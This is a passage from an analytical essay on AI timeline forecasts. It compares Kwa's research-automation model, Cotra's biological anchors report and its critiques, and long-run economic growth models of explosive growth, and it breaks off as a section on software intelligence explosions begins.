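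Research as a whole speeds up much less, because labour is raised to the power α, which is about 0.21 in the middle of Kwa's ranges. At that value, a 100-fold increase in labour multiplies research output by only 2.6. Extra workers partly duplicate one another's efforts and still need compute for their experiments.

Kwa made three deliberately cautious assumptions:

- The time horizon doesn't grow superexponentially. Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, and the model has no separate boost from superhuman research taste.
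- AI never automates all of the research. The share approaches 100% without reaching it, unlike the share of coding in the AI Futures Model.
- Tasks can't substitute for one another. Doing more of what AI is good at never makes up for a task that still needs a person.

One simplification in Kwa's model works in the other direction, letting unlimited compute produce unlimited research progress even with a fixed staff. The AI Futures Model doesn't allow this, but Kwa thinks it makes little difference over the range that matters.

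Kwa's model assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and twofold in 2030, with growth then slowing gradually to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. It also assumes that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and grows 10% a year afterwards. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and most simulations reach 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Kwa calls the parameter values educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date.

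A short calculation shows where the date comes from. Suppose that AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and that 1/v is 2.85, both in the middle of their ranges. Reaching 99% then takes about two million times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year and reaches that level in 5.7 years, in September 2031. The later slowdown and the growing difficulty of finding ideas account for most of the time between then and the forecast date, though automation partly offsets their effect.

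In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, the date depends mostly on β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) and 1/v (how slowly automation proceeds). Setting β to 0.9, near the top of its range, moves the median only to 2034. Slow automation pushes the median to 2036 only if 1/v is above 3.6, where going from 50% to 73% automation takes a 37-fold gain. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and ideas that quickly get harder to find.

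Kwa also expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless society deliberately slows AI down or progress "hits a wall". Progress would hit a wall if growth in compute and staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better architecture, and companies found no new way to turn resources into better models. Slower growth in compute and staff isn't enough on its own, and the model already includes it. Companies have so far scaled up initial training on text, learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning for agents, and the compute a model uses when answering. Kwa thinks finding one or two more things to scale could keep progress going.

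### The same slowdown in both models

The two forecasts assume very different slowdowns. In one, compute growth falls to about 1.35-fold a year from 2028, and in the other it falls to twofold a year from 2030. Kwa's result seems to show that automation protects progress from a compute slowdown, but the protection may differ between the two. The table applies Kwa's equations to both paths, with every parameter in the middle of its range.

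| Growth of compute | 90% automation | 99% automation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.6-fold a year throughout | March 2029 | January 2032 |
| Kwa's path, slowing to 2-fold in 2030 | March 2029 | August 2032 |
| Slowing to 1.35-fold in January 2028 | January 2030 | December 2037 |
| The same, if automation adds no research labour | June 2030 | July 2039 |

Kwa's slowdown delays 99% automation by only about half a year because it is mild and comes late, when AI already does about 95% of the tasks and software supplies about 60% of the growth in effective compute. The harsher slowdown delays 99% automation by almost six years, close to the seven that Whitfill and colleagues found for their milestone. It also moves the date past 2036 without extreme values for β or 1/v and without the rest of Kwa's wall. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about how compute will grow.

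The remaining difference comes from how the two forecasts model software progress. Whitfill and colleagues make algorithmic progress depend on compute alone, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows immediately and in the same proportion. In Kwa's equations, this adjustment is gradual. A year and a half after the harsher slowdown begins, software efficiency is still growing about 2.6-fold a year, down from 4.2-fold. Automation meanwhile keeps adding labour, which brings the last date in the table forward by a year and a half.

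That feedback is weak because Kwa gives labour only 12% to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. Whitfill and colleagues cite a much higher figure for OpenAI, 67%, in an appendix that adds human researchers to their model. In that version, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that result assumes that research staff grow only 1.6-fold a year, as OpenAI's did, and AI could add labour much faster. With the appendix's weights, offsetting a fall in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would take an extra 4.2-fold increase in research labour each year. By Kwa's formula, if automation started at 50%, it would have to reach 88% after one year and 97% after two to supply that labour.

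Events in 2026 suggest that Kwa's middle values understate the feedback. With those values, software progress slows slightly during the year, from fivefold to about 4.4-fold annually, whereas METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed. If METR's estimate is right, slower growth in computing power would slow AI progress less than the table shows.

### Is compute growth slowing?

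Construction times are one reason to expect a slowdown. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. It estimated about half a year to buy $30 million to $1 billion of chips, one to two years to build a $3 billion data centre, and four to five years to build a new chip factory for a $300 billion project. Investors who want to see returns before paying for the next step therefore wait longer each time. On this estimate, a trillion-dollar computing cluster would be delayed from about 2030 to about 2035.

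Builders have so far been quicker than that. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the biggest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years, while Epoch AI had expected two to three. Since August 2024 the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. But based on planned sites, Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that the record would reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips (an Nvidia model that serves as a common unit) in July 2026, stay there until October 2027, and then jump to 3.7 million by January 2028. Over those 18 months the record would double about every 10 months. An unannounced site or a faster expansion could raise the record during the flat period, and companies can also spread their work over several sites.

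The computing capacity of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further within that period, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI also found that shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited production in 2025, so making more processors alone would not have increased it.

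Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so raw computing power also understates how much work agents can do. This difference matters more for Kwa's model, in which AI workers add to research, than for a model in which experiments are the only input.

Demand is not holding growth back. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the supply of tokens, the units of text that models process, at three to four times the previous year's level and demand at about ten times. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that in October Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply.

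Capital investment is using up more of the cash that large technology companies generate. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital investment, fell 70% to $62 billion over twelve months, and in the latest quarter it was negative at every company except Microsoft. Epoch AI had projected in June that investment at five large companies would overtake the cash from their operations at about this time, with investment growing 70% a year and operating cash growing 23%.

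Companies can borrow instead. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing probably won't be the immediate limit. But most of that debt depended on financially stronger companies. Broadcom backed $30 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips. Investors charged up to 5.75% interest on a $24 billion portion with Broadcom's support and 8.5% on the riskier portion without it. This kind of borrowing can grow only while suppliers like Broadcom and Google are willing and able to share the losses.

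Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about a trillion dollars in 2027, only 37% more than they plan for 2026. With chips 30% more cost-effective, that would buy about 1.8 times as much new compute, less than the 2.5-fold growth of recent years. But such early figures tend to be low. The companies' combined plans for 2026 rose from over $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, even after Microsoft cut $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

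The leading AI companies can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic used an estimated 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's supply triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, total investment would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. That is hardly possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

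A slowdown around 2030 is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain. If investment is still growing 50% a year by then and chips are still improving 30% a year, new compute almost doubles each year, as Kwa assumes. The harsher path requires investment to level off almost completely, and to do so in 2028 instead of 2030. The companies were still planning large increases at the end of 2026, but shrinking cash flow makes a sudden halt more plausible than it was a year earlier.

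## The biological anchors forecast

Any forecast that extends computing power to a milestone needs an estimate of how much computing power that milestone requires. Kwa's model starts from how much research AI can already do. In 2020 AI could do too little research for this approach, so *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the human brain as its starting point instead. Ajeya Cotra wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. TAI is transformative AI, which changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

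The biological anchors report is the classic example of a mixed claim. It estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), extends the trend in available effective compute, and forecasts when available compute will reach the required amount. The median forecast was about 2050, which now looks much too late, mostly because the report projected too little growth in effective compute.

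### From brains to training runs

Cotra estimated how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train TAI with 2020 algorithms. Training GPT-3, the leading model at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) lists the six comparisons, or anchors, with their median requirements and the weight Cotra gave each.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Weight |
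| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
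| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

For the brain-sized networks, the formula is

training FLOP = F · H · K · P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶, ten times the report's central estimate for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10¹⁴, and K · P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, roughly 22 trillion. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. (This isn't the same as METR's time horizon.)

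With these values, each second of effective horizon adds about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to the training requirement. A horizon of one minute gives 10³¹ FLOP, a day gives 2 × 10³⁴ and a year gives 7 × 10³⁶. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called H the biggest source of uncertainty. The horizon could be much shorter than the task. A customer service call lasts minutes, but most of what a model must learn to handle one is how to write sensible English, and it gets feedback on that with every word. The horizon could also be years long, because TAI might need abilities that natural selection shaped over generations of that length, such as learning a new skill efficiently.

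### The three trends and the dates

Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen by six orders of magnitude. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly until 2025, then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. After 2025, effective compute would therefore grow by a factor of

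2^(1/2.5) · 2^(1/2.5) · 2^(1/2) ≈ 2.5 a year

Combining this with the anchors gave an 8% chance of TAI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra released the draft with a warning that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved the median to 2040. The most important reason was that Cotra no longer thought TAI must do nearly everything a scientist can do remotely. Cotra now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting AIs could soon automate the rest, and that short horizons were more likely to be enough for this. Cotra had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020.

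### How the errors combine

Let D be the gap between current effective compute and the threshold, in orders of magnitude, and g the growth per year in the same unit, so that tenfold growth is g = 1. The crossing takes D/g years. If the threshold is too low by e orders of magnitude, the true crossing comes later by

delay = e / g

If the compute threshold is six orders of magnitude too low, the forecast is 6 years too early when effective compute grows tenfold a year, 15 years too early at Cotra's 2.5-fold, and 20 years too early at twofold. Errors in the threshold therefore matter less when growth is faster.

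An error in the growth rate g affects the time needed to cross the whole gap. The medium-horizon anchor is 11.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Crossing that gap takes 29 years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but 11 years at 10.7-fold, a retrospective estimate of the actual rate. Cotra would have had to lower the threshold by seven orders of magnitude to bring the date forward as much.

The table starts from GPT-3 in mid-2020. It leaves out the jump in spending that Cotra expected before 2025, which would move the dates in the first column five or six years earlier. It also leaves out the caps, which would push back some of the later dates.

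| Anchor | 2.5-fold a year | 10.7-fold a year | 10.7-fold, then twofold from December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2043 | 2029 | 2034 |
| Genome | 2045 | 2030 | 2038 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 | 2043 |
| Long horizon | 2055 | 2034 | 2051 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 | 2064 |

At Cotra's growth rate the anchors disagree by about 33 years, and at the faster rate by about 13.

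David Roodman, who reviewed the draft in 2020, mainly objected to its "ecumenical" mixing of several anchors. The mixing turned out to have little effect on the median. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), notes that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the estimates, because the high and low ones cancel out. But the report allowed wide uncertainty in the threshold and hardly any in the growth rate, g. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research pointed out that using single values for the halving times instead of distributions made it overconfident. With a wide range for g, the report would have assigned much more than 8% probability to dates before 2030.

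### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander's retrospective draws on *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time* (Crox, 2025), which compared the assumptions of a successor model with Epoch AI's data. According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year in this period, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the gap comes from algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year rather than the expected 30%, a 2.3-fold difference each year. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, would account for roughly the rest. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* finds that their length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It predicts that this growth will stop around 2027 because runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile.

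Cotra took the figure for algorithms mainly from a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 model called AlexNet had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years, reasoning that researchers make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than on a transformative model that nobody has trained yet. Keeping it at 16 months would have moved the table's medium-horizon date from 2049 to 2043, only a third of the way to 2031, so the adjustment wasn't the main problem. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task, and matching AlexNet was an easy task.

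Cotra acknowledges in the report that she gave algorithmic progress the least attention of the four main components. The blogger nostalgebraist complained about this at the time, but only as an aside while arguing that the forecast merely restated Moore's law (the steady fall in the price of computation). By 2022, readers of Cotra's update were citing an estimate that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given task about once a year.

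Better forecasts of algorithmic progress alone would not have corrected the date. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* took inputs from a 2022 forecasting tournament, whose median forecaster expected the compute required to halve every 1.6 years. With the tournament's median inputs, Cotra's model still gave only about a 20% chance of TAI by 2050, so the forecasters must have been much more pessimistic than Cotra about hardware prices or spending. Alexander credits Cotra with predicting both fairly well, but for spending this is true only up to 2025. Cotra expected spending growth to fall to 1.4-fold a year after that, but spending at OpenAI and Anthropic was still growing several-fold a year in November 2026.

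Crox also updated the date in the successor model, which Davidson published in 2023. That model adds AI's own contribution to research and originally put full automation of the economy around 2040. Switching to Epoch AI's growth rates moved the date to late 2034. Crox then based the threshold on how much AI research the models of 2024 could automate, with a central guess of 2.5% of tasks, which lowered the threshold from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. With the old growth rates, the lower threshold alone brought the date forward by eight years, close to the nine that e/g gives. The two changes together gave late 2028, and Crox's average over faster and slower scenarios was 2030.

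### Whether brains are a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the whole method was wrong. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match this around 2010 and that strong AI would follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. In Yudkowsky's imagined dialogue, Moravec argues that even two errors of an order of magnitude would shift the date by only seven years. This is the formula e/g, which does not limit the error in the date if the threshold measures the wrong thing. Moravec had counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the computation needed to train one.

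Yudkowsky thinks Cotra made the same kind of mistake. A brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy so differently. They also use computation differently, so he considers the brain's total computation just as irrelevant. How much computation AI needs depends on how much its designers know, and that relationship is unknown. Since knowledge accumulates, an estimate based on today's methods will predictably be too high.

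Cotra responds to the last point in her report by arguing that by the time one expensive route to TAI is affordable, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Epoch AI therefore describes the result as a "soft upper bound" on the date. This is a good response to the possibility of cheaper methods, but it assumes that the expensive route works. Yudkowsky also doubted that, and suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stop helping not far beyond GPT-3.

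So far Cotra has been right about this. Alexander finds that scaling has mostly continued to work and that the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before 2050 even if the current method was slow, because researchers would then look for a faster one. That conclusion has held up better than Cotra's median.

DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study showed how weak the link to the brain is. It found that companies could train better models with the same computation by using smaller networks and more data. This more efficient method raised Cotra's threshold, because the report fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain and then calculates how much data a network of that size needs. At the 30 or so examples per parameter that one reader gave for Chinchilla, the requirement rises by 2.6 orders of magnitude. At Cotra's growth rate,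 that would have delayed the forecast by six or seven years.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* sets the compute threshold without using biology. It uses scaling laws, which relate a language model's training compute to how well it predicts text. It assumes that a language model could do the work of writing scientific papers if a judge couldn't tell its writing from a human's over the length of a paper. Scaling laws then give an upper bound on the training compute this requires. The interactive model still combines that bound with trends in investment, hardware prices and algorithms, so an error in those trends shifts its forecast date as it would in the biological anchors forecast.

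### The forecast beside today's AI

If effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year since GPT-3, it reached about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP by December 2026. That is above the lifetime anchor and more than two orders of magnitude below the short-horizon anchor. In 2020 Cotra expected models trained with short horizons to speed up or automate over 5% of economically valuable work, including customer service, research assistance and routine coding. AIs now do far more than routine coding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) describes them completing very large software projects when the results are easy to check.

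If AI matches the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, it will use between 10³⁰ and 10³¹ FLOP. It would then meet the lower bar Cotra set in 2022 with about four orders of magnitude less compute than the medium-horizon anchor. By this estimate, the most heavily weighted anchor was too high, although Alexander thinks the anchors fit AI's progress well. Closing the gap would take four years at the recent growth rate and ten at the rate Cotra assumed. The comparison is rough because it uses a single average rate for algorithmic progress and treats the new kinds of training since 2020 as if they were extra compute.

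### If effective compute levels off

Cotra's curve already assumed limits on how far computing prices could fall, algorithms could improve and spending could grow. This is one reason the probability of TAI rises by 39 percentage points between 2030 and 2050 but only 31 between 2050 and 2100.

A lower ceiling would change the forecast much more. With a logistic curve that levels off at 10³³ FLOP, effective compute reaches the short-horizon anchor only about two weeks later than on the exponential curve, but never reaches the medium-horizon, long-horizon or evolution anchors. If growth had stopped in December 2026, effective compute would never reach five of the anchors, which together have 85% of the weight.

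A halt in the growth of physical computing power alone would be less drastic. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, effective compute would still reach the medium-horizon anchor in 2037. That assumption is optimistic, because algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments. If effective compute only doubled each year from December 2026, the medium-horizon date would be 2043, 12 years later than at the recent rate.

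None of these curves affects Cotra's threshold claim that a large enough training run, using roughly the methods of 2020, would produce TAI. To challenge it, a critic would need evidence that larger runs stop producing more capable models. Effective compute has grown by more than six orders of magnitude since GPT-3 without producing such evidence, though this isn't a clean test because companies also added large-scale reinforcement learning.

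## The argument from long-run economic growth

This argument treats economic history, including the Industrial Revolution, as evidence that another leap in growth is coming. World output probably took thousands of years to double in prehistory, but it doubled between 2000 and 2019. If growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, the steady growth of recent decades is a pause in a longer acceleration, and explosive growth would be a return to trend. Explosive growth usually means more than 30% a year. At 30%, the economy doubles about every 2.6 years. Governments would then have little time to deal with any dangers that came with it.

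### More people, more ideas, more people

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer 1993) explains the acceleration with a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. Kremer assumes that for most of history population grew whenever incomes rose above subsistence, so better farming increased the population instead of making people richer. Suppose output is A · p^α, where A is technology, p is population and land is fixed. The population that the land can feed then grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology.

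Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Any number of people can use an idea once somebody has had it, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the population:

growth rate of A = g · p, so growth rate of p = g · p / (1 − α)

where g is inventiveness per person. Twice as many people means twice the growth rate. Kremer's population estimates fit this fairly well up to 1960. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. Kremer also found that among societies with no contact with one another, those that started with more people had faster growth in technology and population.

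A more general equation covers both population and output:

growth rate of y = s · y^B

If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, growth speeds up with size, and y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year:

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s · B · t

When the right side reaches zero, y is infinite. This happens after

t = 1 / (B · current growth rate)

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted this curve to 2,000 years of population data and, apparently as a joke, gave its end date as Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

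### Roodman's forecast of 2047

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2020) applied a version of the equation to world output. The data start in 10,000 BC with $1.6 billion, or 4 million people living on $400 a year each, and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion (in 1990 dollars). The model adds random shocks at every moment, so a plague or an early invention affects everything that follows. Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) shows 20 simulated histories. In one, output explodes by 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

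The best fit has a B of 0.55, which means each doubling of output takes 32% less time than the one before. Starting from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 10⁻⁶⁹, assuming the equation is right.

Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. An infinity in a model is a sign that the model is being used outside the range where it works. Real inventions take time to spread, and the economy depends on limited flows of energy. When Roodman added natural resources that growth uses up to the model, simulated output shot up and then collapsed. Roodman concludes that the world economy is less stable than standard theory suggests and could soar or crash, and that AI is the most plausible cause of a large rise.

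The recent data fit the curve badly. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was surprisingly high given what came before, and growth since 1960 has fallen increasingly behind the model. With data up to 2000, the median end date was 2031. Adding data up to 2019 moved it to 2047, so the remaining wait shrank only from 31 years to 28. A median of 2047 also implies that output was growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, but output actually doubled in 19 years, which is only 3.7% a year. With the actual rate, the formula for t gives an end date of about 2069.

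### Hanson's growth phases

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes much the same history as three phases of exponential growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. This model missed the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But it should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers (three starting sizes, three growth rates and two for how sharp the transitions are). It also treats the transition to industry as unfinished, which implies a further speed-up that hasn't happened.

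Growth became more than a hundred times faster at each transition. If that happened again, output would double every one to three weeks. Hanson estimates when the next phase might start by assuming that the current one will produce roughly as much growth as an earlier one did. The dates range from 1976 to 2120, and two have already passed. Hanson's later *Testing My Growth Model* predicts an economy that doubles every month or faster, starting within about a century.

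The table compares these forecasts with slower growth. The logistic curve starts at the recent pace and levels off at 50 times the output of 2019.

| Curve, starting in 2019 | 10 times 2019 output | 100 times 2019 output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% a year | 2112 | 2205 |
| Recent pace, doubling every 19 years | 2082 | 2145 |
| Logistic | 2088 | never |
| Hyperbola from the actual growth rate, ending in 2069 | 2055 | 2065 |
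| Hyperbola ending in 2047 | 2039 | 2045 |
| Hanson's next phase, if it starts in 2041 | by 2047 | by 2047 |

### Can the early data tell the curves apart?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) doubts that historical data can show that long-run growth was hyperbolic. As far as Garfinkel can tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Growth clearly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but a one-off jump explains this at least as well as millennia of hyperbolic growth.

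A small error in the population estimates can reverse the apparent trend in growth. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, then about every 1,130 years until 1500, which looks like acceleration. If the population in AD 1 was one and a half times Kremer's figure, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,040 years, which means growth slowed.

In a comment on Garfinkel's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that these figures are unreliable but argued that one should then fall back on the simpler hypothesis, which Christiano thinks is continuous acceleration. Christiano also argued that three exponentials fit very badly after 1500, the period with the best data. Roodman added in a reply to Garfinkel that the growth rate needn't be proportional to output, the way Kremer found it was to population, because any B above zero leads to a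 singularity. But Roodman finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and puts significant weight on the possibility that all of those episodes are in the past.

The data therefore can't justify much confidence in either a hyperbola or Hanson's phases. The disagreement is largely about which hypothesis to prefer when the evidence is poor.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's loop depends on extra output leading to extra people, but in the twentieth century extra output stopped having that effect. The world became much richer between the early 1950s and the late 2010s, yet the average number of children per woman fell from almost five to about two and a half. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this change, combined with standard growth theory, can explain both the long acceleration in growth and the steady growth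 of income per person in the richest countries over the past 150 years.

If ideas get harder to find, technology can keep growing at a constant rate only if the number of people looking for them keeps growing. Steady population growth then leads to steady technological progress, with no acceleration.

Roodman points out that population growth in the United States has fallen by three quarters since the 1820s, but income per person has kept growing at about 1.7% a year. This is a difficulty for the view that population growth drives technological progress. Part of the answer is that ideas cross borders. Kremer notes that Belgium is rich because it can use technology from everywhere, most of which it did not invent. World population growth should therefore matter more than national growth, and it kept rising until 1968. Its fall since then should eventually slow technological progress, unless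 a larger share of people go into research.

A hyperbola fitted to past economic growth assumes a feedback loop that no longer works. Anyone who predicts a return to the trend has to explain what would restart the loop.

### If AI can replace workers

AI could restart the loop, because companies can build more computers and copy software much faster than people can raise children. The claim is then about a threshold instead of a trend: growth will become explosive once AI can do most or all human work, whenever that happens.

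Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive the condition from a standard model:

Y = A · K^β

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) · I^λ

K is everything that investment can increase, including AI workers, and I is investment in research. λ measures how much extra research helps, and φ how quickly ideas get harder to find. If investment doubles and stays there, technology eventually rises by a factor of 2^(λ/φ) and K^β by a factor of 2^β. Output therefore more than doubles, and growth accelerates, if

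λ/φ + β > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the US economy. If only people can work, β is capital's share, about 0.3, so λ/φ + β is about 0.62 and growth doesn't explode. If AI can do all the work, β is close to 1 and the sum is about 1.32. If AI can do a fraction x of the work, β is 0.3 + 0.7x, and the sum passes 1 when x reaches about 54%. Just above that point, though, growth would accelerate very slowly.

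The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results are fragile, because growth stays finite if returns to investment diminish even slightly. This is a good objection to models without technological progress, in which β alone has to reach 1. With progress, β can fall to 0.68 before the explosion disappears. If land and other natural resources account for 10% of production, as in one of Roodman's simulations, β is 0.9, still well above that threshold.

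Erdil and Besiroglu also show that AI workers could produce explosive growth without any new technology if they were cheap enough. They estimate that an AI matching a human brain would have cost $15,000 in 2023, assuming it needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that cost, growth would exceed 30% a year if the economy invested at least 20% of its output. If the AI needs ten times as much computation, the economy would have to invest all of its output to grow that fast. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold price drop would take about eight years. This calculation leaves out the cost of robots for physical work.

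### Bottlenecks

Production could still depend on tasks that AI can't do. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made this point in a 2018 model of AI and growth that Erdil and Besiroglu discuss. In what economists call a Baumol effect, when machines make some things very cheap, most of the remaining cost is in whatever is still hard to produce, and slow progress there holds back the whole economy. In the model, growth can stay limited even when machines do almost everything, although automated research can lead to a singularity under some conditions.

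Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how much output could rise before the bottlenecks stop it. If AI does its tasks in unlimited quantity and all other resources move to the remaining fraction f, output is multiplied by

f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is negative and measures how badly the economy copes with a shortage in one task. Based on studies of how easily machines replace workers, they consider values between −1.2 and −0.14 plausible. The table uses −1.

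| Share of tasks AI can't do | Increase in output | Longest transition with growth averaging 30% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 4-fold | 5 years |
| 25% | 16-fold | 11 years |
| 10% | 100-fold | 18 years |
| 1% | 10,000-fold | 35 years |

So explosive growth is still possible with bottlenecks, but it would be temporary, and a slow enough transition would prevent it. The increases are upper limits. If AI supplied only nine times as much work on each task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

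Governments could also slow growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because countries would have to cooperate for decades while giving up enormous wealth and military power. They also consider shortages of land and energy, but find that most arguments of this kind leave out how much growth the shortage would still allow. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against putting much confidence in that figure, because it relies on growth models applied far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested them.

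### Without the hyperbola

The forecast of an explosion around 2047 doesn't survive a change in the assumed growth curve. If past growth was piecewise, with one or two sudden jumps, there is no long acceleration to extend. Hanson's forecast allows for jumps but requires another one, and the only evidence that another will happen is the few that already have. If output follows a logistic curve from its present pace, growth only slows from here.

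The threshold claim survives even if past growth was piecewise, because the model's conclusion doesn't depend on population estimates for 5000 BC. But it loses some support if Garfinkel is right, since Kremer's long historical record is part of the evidence that more inventors mean faster progress. Slower AI progress would delay the growth explosion but might make it steeper, because computers would be cheaper by the time AI could replace workers.

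If progress follows a logistic curve, the threshold claim fails only if the ceiling is low enough. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output by 14, so a limit below 14 times the starting output would end explosive growth within a decade. A limit on AI's abilities could prevent explosive growth entirely. In the simple model, this would require AI to level off before it could do about 54% of human work. If the remaining tasks are serious bottlenecks, lasting acceleration requires AI to do nearly everything, so even a much higher ceiling would prevent it.

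## The software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion requires AI to do only one kind of work, AI research, whereas explosive economic growth would require it to do much of the world's work. AI systems would improve the software that AI runs on, the improved systems would do better research, and progress would keep accelerating without any growth in hardware.

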